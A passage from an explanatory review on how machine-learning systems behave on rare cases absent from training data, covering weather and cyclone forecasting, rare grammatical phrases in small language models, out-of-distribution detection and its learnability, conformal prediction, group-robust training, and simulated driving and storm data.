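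Tsao and colleagues do not explain how they drew the boundary or show how many continuations would match a removed storm by chance. A separate test on floods used altered versions of recorded storms instead of StormGen's own output, and the paper gives two conflicting sets of results for it. The removal test is an exception to the cyclone result, but it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

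### Rare phrases in small language models

Researchers can run removal experiments on text much more easily, because small language models are quick to train. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days". English speakers accept these, although "a" normally goes with a singular noun and "a five days" is wrong. Such phrases are rare, and a model that handles them correctly might have memorised a few examples or learned the pattern from other phrases.

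Misra and Mahowald trained Transformers from scratch on a collection of text comparable in size to the language a child encounters. They trained some models on the full collection and others on a version without the sentences in which they had found the pattern. They then tested whether the models gave a correct new phrase a higher probability than corrupted versions of it, such as one with the adjective and the number in the wrong order. The models trained without those sentences still partly learned the pattern.

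As a control, Misra and Mahowald compared the real pattern with altered versions that English does not use. The models learned the real pattern better, even without examples of it, so something else in the text must have helped them learn it. Tests with other versions of the training text suggested that related phrases helped, such as "a few days", in which "a" also goes with a plural noun. They conclude that the models generalised from these more common phrases to the rare one. In another experiment, the models learned the pattern better when they saw more varied examples of it.

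In *Unpacking Let Alone*, Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models also learn what a rare construction means, using "let alone", as in "she can't run a mile, let alone a marathon". A reader has to know how the expression fits into a sentence and that a marathon is harder than a mile, so the researchers tested form and meaning separately. The models, again trained on roughly as much language as a child encounters, were sensitive to the form even when the researchers had removed related constructions from the training data. However, they did not make correct inferences about the meaning.

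A model could therefore produce or accept the expression correctly and still misinterpret it. A test of grammar alone would not detect this, much as scores for ordinary weather did not reveal FourCastNet's failure on strong storms. Both studies used small models and little text, so they don't show what a large commercial model would learn about either construction.

### Whether related cases predict success

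These experiments give some evidence that a model can handle a missing case if its training data contain related ones. Training on strong cyclones in one ocean improved forecasts in another, training on heavy rain elsewhere made the Dubai forecast possible, and training on "a few days" apparently helped models learn "a beautiful five days". The Dubai and phrase experiments are especially useful because the researchers named the related cases in advance, then changed or removed them and measured the effect.

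However, related cases were not always enough. GraphCast underestimated heavy rainfall even though its training data included stronger storms of the same type, and models that learned the form of "let alone" did not learn its meaning. Related cases may not always be necessary either, since models learned that form even after the researchers had removed the related constructions. But other sentences, which the researchers had not thought to remove, may have supplied the same information.

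The kind of novelty also seems to matter. Dubai's storm combined values of wind and humidity that had each occurred there before, and "a beautiful five days" combines familiar words in an unusual order. FourCastNet failed on the Category 5 cyclones, which required it to predict pressures lower than any in its training data for the tropics. The successes may therefore be closer to filling a gap between known cases than to going beyond them. Sun and colleagues similarly suggest that if GraphCast represents similar storms in similar ways wherever they occur, a storm unprecedented for Dubai may lie between familiar examples inside the model.

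The idea is hard to apply in advance because someone has to decide which cases count as related. A developer who judged storms by pressure alone would have found thousands of deep storms in FourCastNet's reduced training data and expected the model to forecast a Category 5 cyclone. Meteorologists understand what drives those storms, so they know why they are different. Many other rare hazards have no comparable theory, so the developer may learn which similarities mattered only after the system has failed.

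## Recognising an input unlike the training data

A developer who cannot predict how a system will behave on cases missing from its training data may settle for a system that can recognise such cases and hand over the decision. For example, a self-driving car whose training data contain no pedestrians in thick fog would only have to detect that the scene is unfamiliar and slow down.

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. The term does not fit rare cases perfectly, because a rare case can come from the same distribution and be missing from the training data by chance. In both situations a detector has only the new input and the training examples to work with, so most of the research applies to rare cases too.

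### The reject option

A model with a reject option can report that it has no reliable prediction, usually because its confidence is low. Typically, a person then examines the input and decides. Suppose that a wrong decision costs £100 and a manual check costs £5. If the model gives its preferred answer a probability of $p$, acting on that answer costs $100(1-p)$ pounds on average. The model should therefore hand over whenever $p$ is below 0.95, but this rule works only if the probabilities are accurate.

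Most classifiers are least confident near the decision boundary, where two answers are equally probable, and more confident farther from it. Varshney and Alemzadeh explain that this makes sense where there are many samples, because the boundary there runs through ambiguous inputs that occur with both labels, such as employees with similar records of whom some resigned and some stayed. Where there are no samples, inductive bias alone may have determined the boundary's position, so they call distance from it "fairly meaningless". They recommend sending every rare combination of features to a person, however far it is from the boundary.

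That advice requires some other way to recognise a rare combination. When each input has only a few recorded features, a developer can count the training examples that share the combination. Almost every photograph is a unique combination of pixels, so for images the developer needs a score for how unfamiliar an input is.

### Five ways to score an input

All the main methods compute a score for each input and compare it with a threshold. Developers can set the threshold using ordinary inputs alone, for example so that 5 per cent of them raise a false alarm. The number of unfamiliar inputs the detector misses at that threshold depends on the method's assumptions about the unseen region.

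**Softmax confidence.** The detector takes the classifier's probabilities for the known classes and flags the input if the largest one is too low. This assumes that the classifier will be unsure in the unseen region. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a classifier's uncertainty concerns which known label fits, not whether any of them does. A network that distinguishes cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat if the aeroplane has a feature that separates the two. As described earlier, ReLU classifiers can even become more confident farther from the data.

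A classifier can also have low confidence on familiar kinds of input. Many ordinary photographs show several objects, so the classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with images of unknown classes, confidence was higher for the ordinary photograph in only about 60 per cent of random pairs, where guessing would give 50.

**Density estimates.** Here the developer ignores the labels, fits a model of how probable each input is, and flags inputs with a low estimated density. For rare cases this seems the natural choice, since a rare case is by definition improbable. But the odds that an input $x$ is unfamiliar depend on two densities,

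$$\frac{P(\text{unfamiliar}\mid x)}{P(\text{familiar}\mid x)}=\frac{\pi\,f_{\text{out}}(x)}{(1-\pi)\,f_{\text{in}}(x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of unfamiliar inputs. The training data provide information only about $f_{\text{in}}$. A detector that uses $f_{\text{in}}$ alone in effect assumes that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the whole space.

Whether training data are spread evenly depends on the units used to record them. If a car's training speeds are spread evenly from 0 to 30 metres per second, speeds of 1 and 30 have the same density. If the developer records the squares of the same speeds instead, the density at a speed of 30 is a thirtieth of the density at a speed of 1.

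A more accurate density model can be a worse detector of unfamiliar inputs. In an example by Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. For a random pair with one input of each kind, the true density of the familiar inputs is lower at the unfamiliar input about 86 per cent of the time. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, ranks the pair correctly 92 per cent of the time because it assigns lower density to larger numbers.

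**Distance in feature space.** The last layers of a network work with a list of numbers, called features, that earlier layers have computed from the input. Let $e(x)$ be this list, $\mu_c$ its average over the training examples of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary within classes. A common score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class,

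$$d(x)=\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(e(x)-\mu_c).$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the mean of the training data, relative to the spread of that data. If the features vary independently, a deviation of 6 in a feature with a standard deviation of 3 adds 4 to the squared distance, while a deviation of 2 in a feature with a standard deviation of 0.5 adds 16.

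The distance score relies on unfamiliar inputs having unusual values of the features that the network learned for its task. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The score ordered only 53.7 per cent of pairs correctly, because the training task did not require features that separate cats from dogs. On larger networks, keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised this percentage by more than 10 points on average. However, finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the directions that worked best for one set of images made detection worse on others.

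**Disagreement within an ensemble.** A developer can train several networks with different random seeds and flag inputs on which they disagree. If $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

$$H(\text{average prediction})=\text{average of the networks' own }H+\text{disagreement}.$$

Suppose two networks each assign a probability of 50 per cent to the class "pedestrian". The total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it from the uncertainty in each network's own prediction, because the networks agree. If one network assigns 100 per cent and the other 0, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it comes from their disagreement.

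This method relies on the networks extrapolating differently in the unseen region. Changing the seed sometimes makes them do so, as in the BERT experiments. But networks with the same architecture and data share most of their inductive bias, so they can all be wrong in the same direction, as with the forecasts for Hurricane Lee.

**Bayesian posterior spread.** A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior over its parameters, updates it with the training data to obtain a posterior, and averages the predictions of networks drawn from that posterior. A detector based on this method flags inputs on which these predictions vary widely. It relies on the prior to produce a sensible variety of functions where there are no data, although developers usually choose the prior for convenience.

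Li and colleagues point out a problem with this measure. More training examples of the known classes narrow the posterior and make the predictions agree more, even though the world contains as many unknown kinds of object as before. In their experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made a Bayesian detector worse.

### When the prior decides

The posterior narrows only for parameters that the data constrain. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) studied the effect of the unconstrained parameters, using a sampling method that approximates the posterior much more accurately than the usual methods. On ordinary test photographs, a Bayesian network was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than a conventionally trained one. On heavily pixelated versions, the Bayesian network's accuracy was 44 per cent,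 compared with 69 per cent for the conventional network.

Their explanation starts with images of handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are always black and have the value zero. A unit in the first layer computes

$$z=\phi\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i+b\Big),$$

where $\phi$ is the activation function. The weight $w_i$ of a corner pixel always multiplies zero, so it has no effect on any training prediction and its posterior is identical to its prior. Each network drawn from the posterior has a random weight there. If noise or fog brightens the corners of a new image, those random weights distort the result. Conventional training with a penalty on large weights pushes the unused ones to zero, so the network ignores the corners.

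The same thing happens whenever some features always vary together in training. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, the data determine only the sum $w_1+w_2$, and the prior determines how that sum divides between the two weights. The division affects predictions only for inputs in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ.

These results are about accuracy. The random weights should also make the sampled networks disagree, so the posterior spread could still serve as a warning when the network misclassifies an image. The size of that spread would depend on the prior, since the data contain no information about those weights. Izmailov and colleagues improved accuracy with a new prior that keeps weights small in directions absent from the training data. This assumes that such directions are irrelevant, which is reasonable for noise in the corner of an image but would be wrong for a warning light that had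 never come on in training.

### When detection is learnable

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that in several settings no method can avoid these assumptions. They call detection learnable if some method trained only on familiar examples gets ever closer to the best available detector as the examples accumulate, whichever of the permitted kinds of unfamiliar input turn up later. A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), sets out the conditions for learnability.

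Detection is generally not learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose light fog occurs both in ordinary driving and in some new set of conditions. A detector makes the fewest mistakes by flagging light fog if the new conditions are common in use, and by accepting it if they are uncommon. The training data come only from ordinary driving and are the same in either case, so no method can make the best choice in both.

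Ruling out overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee detection either, because a finite sample leaves gaps between its examples, and an input in a gap could be of either kind. For detectors built from standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital photographs is finite, but so large that the result offers little practical assurance. Fang and colleagues also conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

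Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, but show that modest further assumptions can be enough. One is that every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance $\tau$ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept any input within $\tau$ of a training example and flag everything else. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. Detection is also learnable if the two groups do not overlap and the probability density of one of them changes smoothly.

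This detector raises a false alarm when an input from the training distribution has no training example nearby. The total probability of such inputs is a kind of missing mass. The theorem counts these alarms as errors, but the inputs are the rare cases that a developer worried about safety would want to flag. The hard part is choosing a measure of distance. A photograph of a foggy road with a child in the distance may differ by only a few pixels from a training photograph of the empty road, so a detector that measures distance in pixels would accept it.

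### Coverage on average and for each input

Conformal prediction avoids assumptions about the shape of the distribution and still comes with a guarantee. Instead of a single answer, it gives a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the version known as split conformal prediction:

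1. Train any model on one part of the data.
2. Measure its errors on the rest, the calibration examples.
3. For 95 per cent coverage with $n$ calibration examples, take the error in position $0.95(n+1)$, rounded up, counting from the smallest.
4. Around each new prediction, report a range that extends by this error in both directions.

With 99 calibration examples, the range extends by the 95th smallest error. If the new example comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has at least a 95 per cent chance of being among the smallest 95. This holds for any model, good or bad.

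The guarantee is an average over all inputs. If the ranges cover the true value for 96 per cent of common inputs, which make up 99 per cent of all cases, and never cover it for the rare 1 per cent, the overall coverage is

$$0.99\times0.96+0.01\times0=0.9504,$$

so the method keeps its promise of 95 per cent while failing on every rare case. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose predictions hold for 95 per cent of patients overall but for none under the age of 25.

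In the braking example, suppose a network's errors at ordinary speeds give a range of 2 metres either way. At 50 metres per second, a network that extrapolates in a straight line would report 129 to 133 metres, although the car needs 156 metres to stop. The guarantee still holds if such speeds are rare enough.

Barber and colleagues recount earlier proofs that no method can usefully guarantee 95 per cent coverage for each individual input without assumptions about the distribution. When inputs vary continuously, the relationship between input and answer could jump at any input, so a method has to allow for every possible jump, and its ranges have infinite average length at almost every input. A theorem in the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that such a method would have to include each conceivable answer, however implausible, at least 95 per cent of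 the time.

A compromise is to demand 95 per cent coverage in every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population. Raising the overall coverage achieves this, because if the ranges miss at most $0.05\,\delta$ of all cases, they miss at most 5 per cent of any such group, even if all the misses fall within it. For groups of 10 per cent, the overall coverage must be 99.5 per cent. For a case that occurs once in 100,000, the ranges may miss only one input in two million, and split conformal prediction then needs at least 1,999,999 calibration examples to give a finite range. Barber and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method can give much shorter ranges on average than this approach does.

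Researchers also study guarantees for a limited collection of groups, such as patients who resemble one another. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) continues work on relaxed guarantees of this kind. These guarantees can help a small group that appears in the calibration data, but if a group has no calibration examples, the method has no errors from which to calculate a range.

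### How well current detectors do

Detectors can still be useful despite these limits. The impossibility results apply to methods that must work for every kind of unfamiliar input, and a particular system may receive only kinds that are easy to recognise. How often detectors succeed therefore has to be measured.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested 21 detectors on a strong image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They set each detector's threshold so that it raised a false alarm on 5 per cent of ordinary images. A detector that guessed at random would therefore miss 95 per cent of unfamiliar images. The table shows the percentage that the best detector missed on some of the collections.

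| Collection of unfamiliar images | Missed by the best detector |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% |
| NINCO, checked by hand for familiar objects | 16.9% |
| Textures | 21.2% |
| Species | 40.2% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

The figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best detector for each collection after seeing the results, while a developer has to choose beforehand. But some of the older collections contain familiar objects by mistake, which makes detectors look worse than they are.

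Fi-ImageNet-1k is deliberately difficult, with 655 images that misled the people who built ImageNet. Each had one of the 1,000 ImageNet labels but shows something else, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. With so few images, the percentages are uncertain by up to about 4 points, which is far less than the gap between this collection and the others.

The best practical result on Fi-ImageNet-1k came from models that compare images with text. The detector measures how similar an image is to the names of the known classes and to a list of other names, and flags it if too little of the total similarity belongs to the known classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues had a language model suggest 20 close relatives of each known class, which gave about 19,600 extra names. With these names, the best model still missed 51 per cent of the unfamiliar images. When they instead supplied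 the correct names of the objects in the test images, it missed only 6 per cent. The model could therefore tell most of the objects apart when given the right names, but a developer who had those names would already know which cases were missing.

Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs has the same problem. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. In another experiment, they trained a network to be unsure about a broad set of outside images. This improved detection on most of their tests but lowered accuracy by more than 10 per cent on altered versions of familiar images. That loss is serious because a self-driving car, for example, should usually keep driving correctly in light rain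 instead of treating it as unknown.

A detector can also do well on a broad collection but fail on particular kinds of input. In an almond task described in *ICONIC-444* (2026), the detector with the best average result had one of its two error rates held at 5 per cent, and the other reached 93.4 per cent for rye flakes and 79.4 per cent for blanched peanuts. In language, Li and colleagues found that confidence scores missed more than 92 per cent of sentence pairs from two outside datasets, which is close to guessing. One of these datasets is very similar to the training data, so failing to flag its pairs would often be harmless.

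Even an imperfect detector can improve a system that has other safeguards. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that, when combined with a detector, a small model that screens a language model's prompts and responses outperformed one 20 times its size.

### False alarms and rare cases

A detector with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent will mostly flag ordinary inputs if the rare cases are much rarer than that. For example, if a case turns up once in 100,000 inputs, a million inputs would include about ten of them. A detector as good as the best one on NINCO would catch about eight of the ten but also flag about 50,000 ordinary inputs, so only about one alarm in 6,000 would be for the rare case.

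Whether this is acceptable depends on how much of a burden the alarms are. A hospital might accept 50,000 short checks to prevent eight deaths. Some of the alarms would also flag other rare cases that deserve attention. But a person who has dismissed thousands of false alarms may dismiss the real one as well. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of alarms, but the detector then misses more of the rare inputs.

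### Handing over in milliseconds

Manual inspection suited the employee records at IBM because the answers weren't urgent. Varshney and Alemzadeh write that when decisions take milliseconds, the only usable options resemble a dead man's switch, which stops a train if the driver lets go of the controls. The system has to shut down in a reasonable way without waiting for a person to understand the situation.

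A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 56 metres to stop with the brakes from the earlier example. Every second that the driver spends looking up and working out what is wrong adds 30 metres. The car can therefore realistically hand over to the driver only if the warning comes well before the danger.

False alarms matter even more at this speed. A detector that scores ten camera images a second scores 36,000 an hour. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it would raise 1,800 false alarms an hour. Reducing them to one an hour would require a rate below 0.003 per cent. Successive images are similar, so many of the alarms would come in clusters. The developer could also require an alarm to last for several images before the car reacts, but waiting for five images takes half a second, during which the car travels 15 metres.

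Predicting unfamiliar states before they occur can give an earlier warning. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes an autonomous ship that uses one model to predict the next state and a second to check whether that state is unfamiliar. The prediction may be poor in unfamiliar conditions, when the warning matters most. The review treats detection as only one part of monitoring an autonomous system.

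The response to an alarm also has to be safe in a situation that the system does not recognise. For surgical robots, Varshney and Alemzadeh mention switching to conventional surgery, postponing the operation or restarting the machine. All three depend on a surgeon being there to take over. A car can brake or pass control to a simpler backup controller, but braking hard on a motorway can cause a collision, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air.

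## Adding rare cases or building in assumptions

A developer can try to improve a system's response to a rare case before the system is used, rather than relying only on recognising unfamiliar inputs later. They can add examples of the case to the training data or build an assumption about it into the learner. Artificial examples also contain assumptions, because a person has to decide, or a model has to predict, what the rare case looks like and what happens next.

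### Collecting and reweighting examples

The most direct remedy is to record the missing case. If a pedestrian steps out in thick fog in one of every 10,000 driving situations, a company that records at random needs about ten million situations to collect 1,000 examples. If one situation in 50 has thick fog, sending cars out only in fog reduces this to 200,000. This reduction depends on the company already knowing that fog matters. In the CoinRun experiment, moving the coin in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but by then the researchers knew that the agents had ignored the coin's position.

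Targeted collection makes fog more common in the training set than it is in use. A developer can correct for this with importance weights, which count some training examples more than others. Training then minimises

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\,L(h(x_i),y_i),\qquad w_i=\frac{f_{\text{use}}(x_i)}{f_{\text{train}}(x_i)} .$$

If snow makes up 1 per cent of the training data and 5 per cent of actual driving, each snow example gets a weight of 5 and every other example a weight of about 0.96. The method assumes that the developer knows these proportions and that the right output for a given input is the same in both settings.

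If the training set contains no snow, the weighted loss has no snow term for the weights to change. In the voter table, functions A to D all fit the six training rows, so their weighted loss is zero whatever the weights.

Weights can also do little for a case that has a few examples. Large networks often fit every training example almost perfectly, and multiplying a loss of zero by five still gives zero. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, met this problem with a method that minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

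$$\min_h\ \max_g\ \frac1{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}L(h(x_i),y_i).$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. One dataset combines photographs of water birds and land birds with separate background pictures of water or land, which makes four groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show water birds on land. The other two tasks are recognising hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blond men are rare, and classifying the sentence pairs of MNLI. The table gives the worst group's test accuracy in per cent.

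| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group-robust, usual settings | Group-robust, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 86.0 |
| Hair colour | 41.1 | 41.1 | 88.3 |
| Sentence pairs | 65.7 | 66.4 | 77.7 |

With the usual settings, the networks fitted nearly all the training examples in every group, so the new objective had little left to improve. Stopping early prevents a perfect fit, and the objective then affects which groups the remaining errors fall in. Ordinary training leaves errors in the small groups. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped it early on the bird images, accuracy in the worst group was only 6.7 per cent. Group-robust training leaves more errors in the large groups instead, and its average accuracy was 1.1 to 4.1 percentage points lower than that of full ordinary training. A strong penalty on large parameters worked almost as well on the birds (84.6 per cent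 for the worst group) and lowered average accuracy by only 0.7 points.

Small groups also generalise less well. With the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest bird group but by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding an allowance of $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss so that training concentrates more on small groups. Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant the developer chooses. The allowance doubles when a group shrinks to a quarter of its size, and is undefined for a group with no examples.

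Group-robust training assumes that the data a model sees in use will be some mixture of the groups the developer has named. Its results are good evidence that a network can learn a case from a few dozen examples much better than ordinary training suggests. It doesn't help with a bird photographed indoors, which belongs to none of the four groups.

### Artificial driving scenes

A simulator calculates what a car's sensors would record in a scene that an engineer specifies. A generative model learns from data to produce such scenes. Both can supply inputs that nobody has recorded, but using those inputs assumes that the simulator's rules or the model's learned patterns still hold for them. In their survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, Zeng and Dong (2026) warn of gaps between simulation and reality, and add that more realistic images do not necessarily lead to safer driving.

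Waymo (2026) describes a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional environments. It can simulate events that are "almost impossible to capture at scale in reality", such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. Engineers can alter a scene by writing a text prompt or by changing the driving action or the layout, and the simulator generates camera images and lidar data (distances measured with lasers). According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, traditional simulators learned only from driving data, while this one also uses Genie 3's broader knowledge of the world.

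Waymo thus replaces the missing driving data with an assumption that this general knowledge is accurate about how an elephant moves near a car and how the animal appears to a laser sensor. Martechvibe, a trade publication, noted that the announcement included no benchmark comparisons or independent validation. The announcement shows that Waymo can generate such scenes, but not that they make its cars safer.

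### Survivorship bias in driving data

Generated scenes can also be wrong in a consistent direction. A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will develop if the car follows a given path, and a driving system can use it to compare possible actions. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argues that these models learn from data in which nearly every conflict ended safely. Collisions are already rare, and the drivers recording the data usually brake or swerve in time to prevent them.

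Suppose these drivers brake whenever a pedestrian is too close and keep going only when there is enough room. The recordings then include dangerous situations, but they don't show what happens when a driver fails to brake in one. Every time a driver keeps going, the outcome is safe, so a model can learn that keeping going is safe even when a pedestrian is close. Recording more miles with the same drivers would only add more examples of this misleading pattern.

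The researchers tested two existing world models, Vista and GEM, on dashcam recordings of 100 accidents. Each model received one image and the car's actual path, from about 2, 1.5, 1 or 0.5 seconds before the impact, and generated a short video of what would follow. The researchers checked by eye whether the video contained a collision. Even when the models started from half a second before the impact, most of the videos showed no collision. In many of them, the car left its given path, or the vehicle ahead kept pace so the gap never closed. In one of Vista's videos, a van crossing the road vanished.

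The researchers then trained a new model on 7,700 clips of routine driving and 7,939 clips from accident recordings, 6,194 of which showed a crash. They weighted the parts of the image showing other road users more heavily in the loss, because the background otherwise dominates training. In a further test, a research van approached a pedestrian dummy that crossed its path, and they used each model's predictions to choose between braking and driving on.

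| Test | New model | Vista | GEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision predicted half a second before a real one | 86% | 9% | 12% |
| Collision predicted in safe clips from the accident recordings | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Right choice before the dummy crossed (drive on) | 90% | 100% | not tested |
| Right choice as the dummy crossed (brake) | 100% | 30% | not tested |

The improvement on accidents is far too large to be due to chance. The rate of false collisions is less certain, because four errors in only 50 clips are consistent with a true rate of about 3 to 19 per cent. On 100 clips of routine driving from another dataset, no model's rate exceeded 1 per cent. Each figure for the dummy test comes from 30 images in six trials, and all three of the new model's errors were needless braking just before the dummy moved.

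The model also helped in 200 benchmark scenes where two driving systems proposed different paths and only one was acceptable. Using its predictions to choose between the paths gave a driving score of 0.783, compared with 0.637 for Vista and 0.959 for always choosing the better path.

These results support the explanation, but the new model differs from Vista and GEM in its design and loss function as well as its data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the crash videos. The test accidents came from the same collection as the training accidents, so the model may do worse on kinds of crash missing from that collection. The model cannot yet steer a real car, because it takes about 23 seconds to generate a 25-frame video.

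### Asking people about situations that have not happened

An artificial input is useful for training only if someone knows the right response to it. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) generated hypothetical situations and had users label them as good, unsafe or neutral. They trained a network on these labels to predict how desirable a situation is, and an agent used the network's predictions to plan its actions.

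The method searches for four kinds of hypothetical behaviour: behaviour that several copies of the network rate most differently, behaviour rated highest, behaviour rated lowest, and behaviour least like earlier examples. The highest-rated behaviour can reveal mistakes that an agent would exploit. A further term in the search keeps the situations reasonably realistic. In a simple navigation task, the network learned to recognise all the unsafe states, and the agent never entered one. Agents trained with the comparison methods failed 75 per cent of the time.

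The users in this experiment were computer programs that always gave the right label. Real people might be unsure about a strange situation or unable to make sense of it. The method also assumes that the model can generate the dangerous situations. Still, it provides both the missing input and the right output, whereas a simulator often provides only the input.

### Artificial storms

Weather researchers can generate training examples with a physics-based model. Kieu, Luong and Nguyen (2025), in *NWP-Based Deep Learning for Tropical Cyclone Intensity Prediction*, argue that ERA5's grid is too coarse to show the inner structure of a cyclone, whose eye may be only 30 to 50 kilometres in radius. They ran ten simulations of ten days each at a resolution of 2 kilometres and saved the state every ten minutes, which gave 14,400 examples. The simulations used different formulas for processes such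 as cloud formation, because no single set represents all cyclones best.

Kieu and colleagues report that networks estimate a storm's intensity better when the training data include these fine-scale processes. However, they tested the networks on a simulation held back from training, so they showed this only for storms in the weather model. That model kept the sea at a constant temperature and used approximate formulas. A network trained on its output will learn any errors these simplifications introduce.

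Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, start from real storms instead and look for small changes in the weather that would have made them extreme. In September 2022, Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic to Canada. The researchers wanted a version that turned west and struck the American coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with learned corrections, and minimised

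$$J=(z-g)^2+\alpha\cdot(\text{average squared change to the starting weather})+\text{a penalty for noise}.$$

Here $z$ is the forecast height of a surface of constant pressure at the place where Sandy came ashore, and $g$ is a very low target, which corresponds to an intense storm. The constant $\alpha$ determines how strongly the method discourages large changes. Because the model is differentiable, the researchers could calculate how each small change in the starting weather would affect $J$. They adjusted the starting weather to reduce $J$ and repeated this 1,000 times. This resembles training a network, except that it changes the input rather than the parameters.

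The altered Fiona turned west and reached a pressure of 919 hPa at the target, compared with 976 in the unaltered forecast and 940 in the real Sandy. Most of the effect came from changing a trough in the jet stream, which then merged with the hurricane. Four other hurricanes gave similar results, with pressures between 922 and 936 hPa.

Hakim and Agrawal stress that the method gives no probability for these storms. How extreme the storms are depends partly on the arbitrary choice of $\alpha$. With no penalty on changes to the starting weather, the altered Fiona's pressure fell to 896 hPa. With ten times the standard penalty, it fell only to 950 hPa. The researchers also made 1,000 random changes of similar average size, and none produced a storm remotely like the altered one. By the $3/n$ rule, fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such random changes would produce one. This is not the probability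 of such a storm in nature, because real weather does not vary in the way the random changes did.

Without a probability for the artificial storms, a developer cannot calculate their importance weights for training. A model may predict disasters from ordinary weather if the storms get too much weight, or learn nothing from them if they get too little. Hakim and Agrawal suggest training a forecasting model on their storms as a future experiment, but have not done so. It is therefore unknown whether FourCastNet would have predicted real Category 5 cyclones after training on artificial ones.

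### Structure built into the learner

A developer who has no examples of the rare cases can restrict the functions that the learner may return. The restriction then at least partly determines what the system does in those cases. The developer cannot use the test data to check whether the restriction is right for them, so it has to be justified in some other way.

Physical equations constrain a model's predictions the most. In the braking example, the formula $d=v^2/2a$, with a deceleration of $a=8$, gives the correct 156 metres at a speed of 50. But if all the measurements come from dry roads and the car later brakes on a wet road, where $a=4$, it needs 312 metres, twice the prediction.

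Equations also help only with the processes a model represents. The version of NeuralGCM behind the altered storms has grid cells about 300 kilometres wide. Its ordinary forecast followed Fiona's real path closely but put the pressure at 985 to 990 hPa most of the time, when it was really 930 to 935. When Hakim and Agrawal ran the altered Fiona on two finer grids, its pressure was 927 and 929 hPa, close to the original result. This makes the storm more credible, although even the finest grid does not resolve a hurricane's core.

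A monotonic constraint requires that the output never falls as a given input rises. If the measured braking distance at 30 metres per second is 56 metres, the prediction at 50 metres per second must be at least 56 metres. This rules out the network that returned to the average of 19 metres, but not the method that copied the nearest measurement. If the real relationship changes direction, the constrained model is certain to be wrong. For example, a larger dose of a drug may help patients throughout the tested range but poison them beyond it, and a model whose predicted benefit can never fall as the dose rises could not predict that harm.

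A symmetry determines the answer for an unseen input from a known one, as the rule about reversed votes did for the two missing rows of the voter table. If the true function lacks that symmetry, the answer for at least one of those rows is wrong. Geometry can supply a similar constraint. Zeng and Dong describe a generator called OmniGen that produces camera and lidar data from one shared map of the scene. The map keeps an object in the same place in both kinds of data, but it doesn't determine what the object does next.

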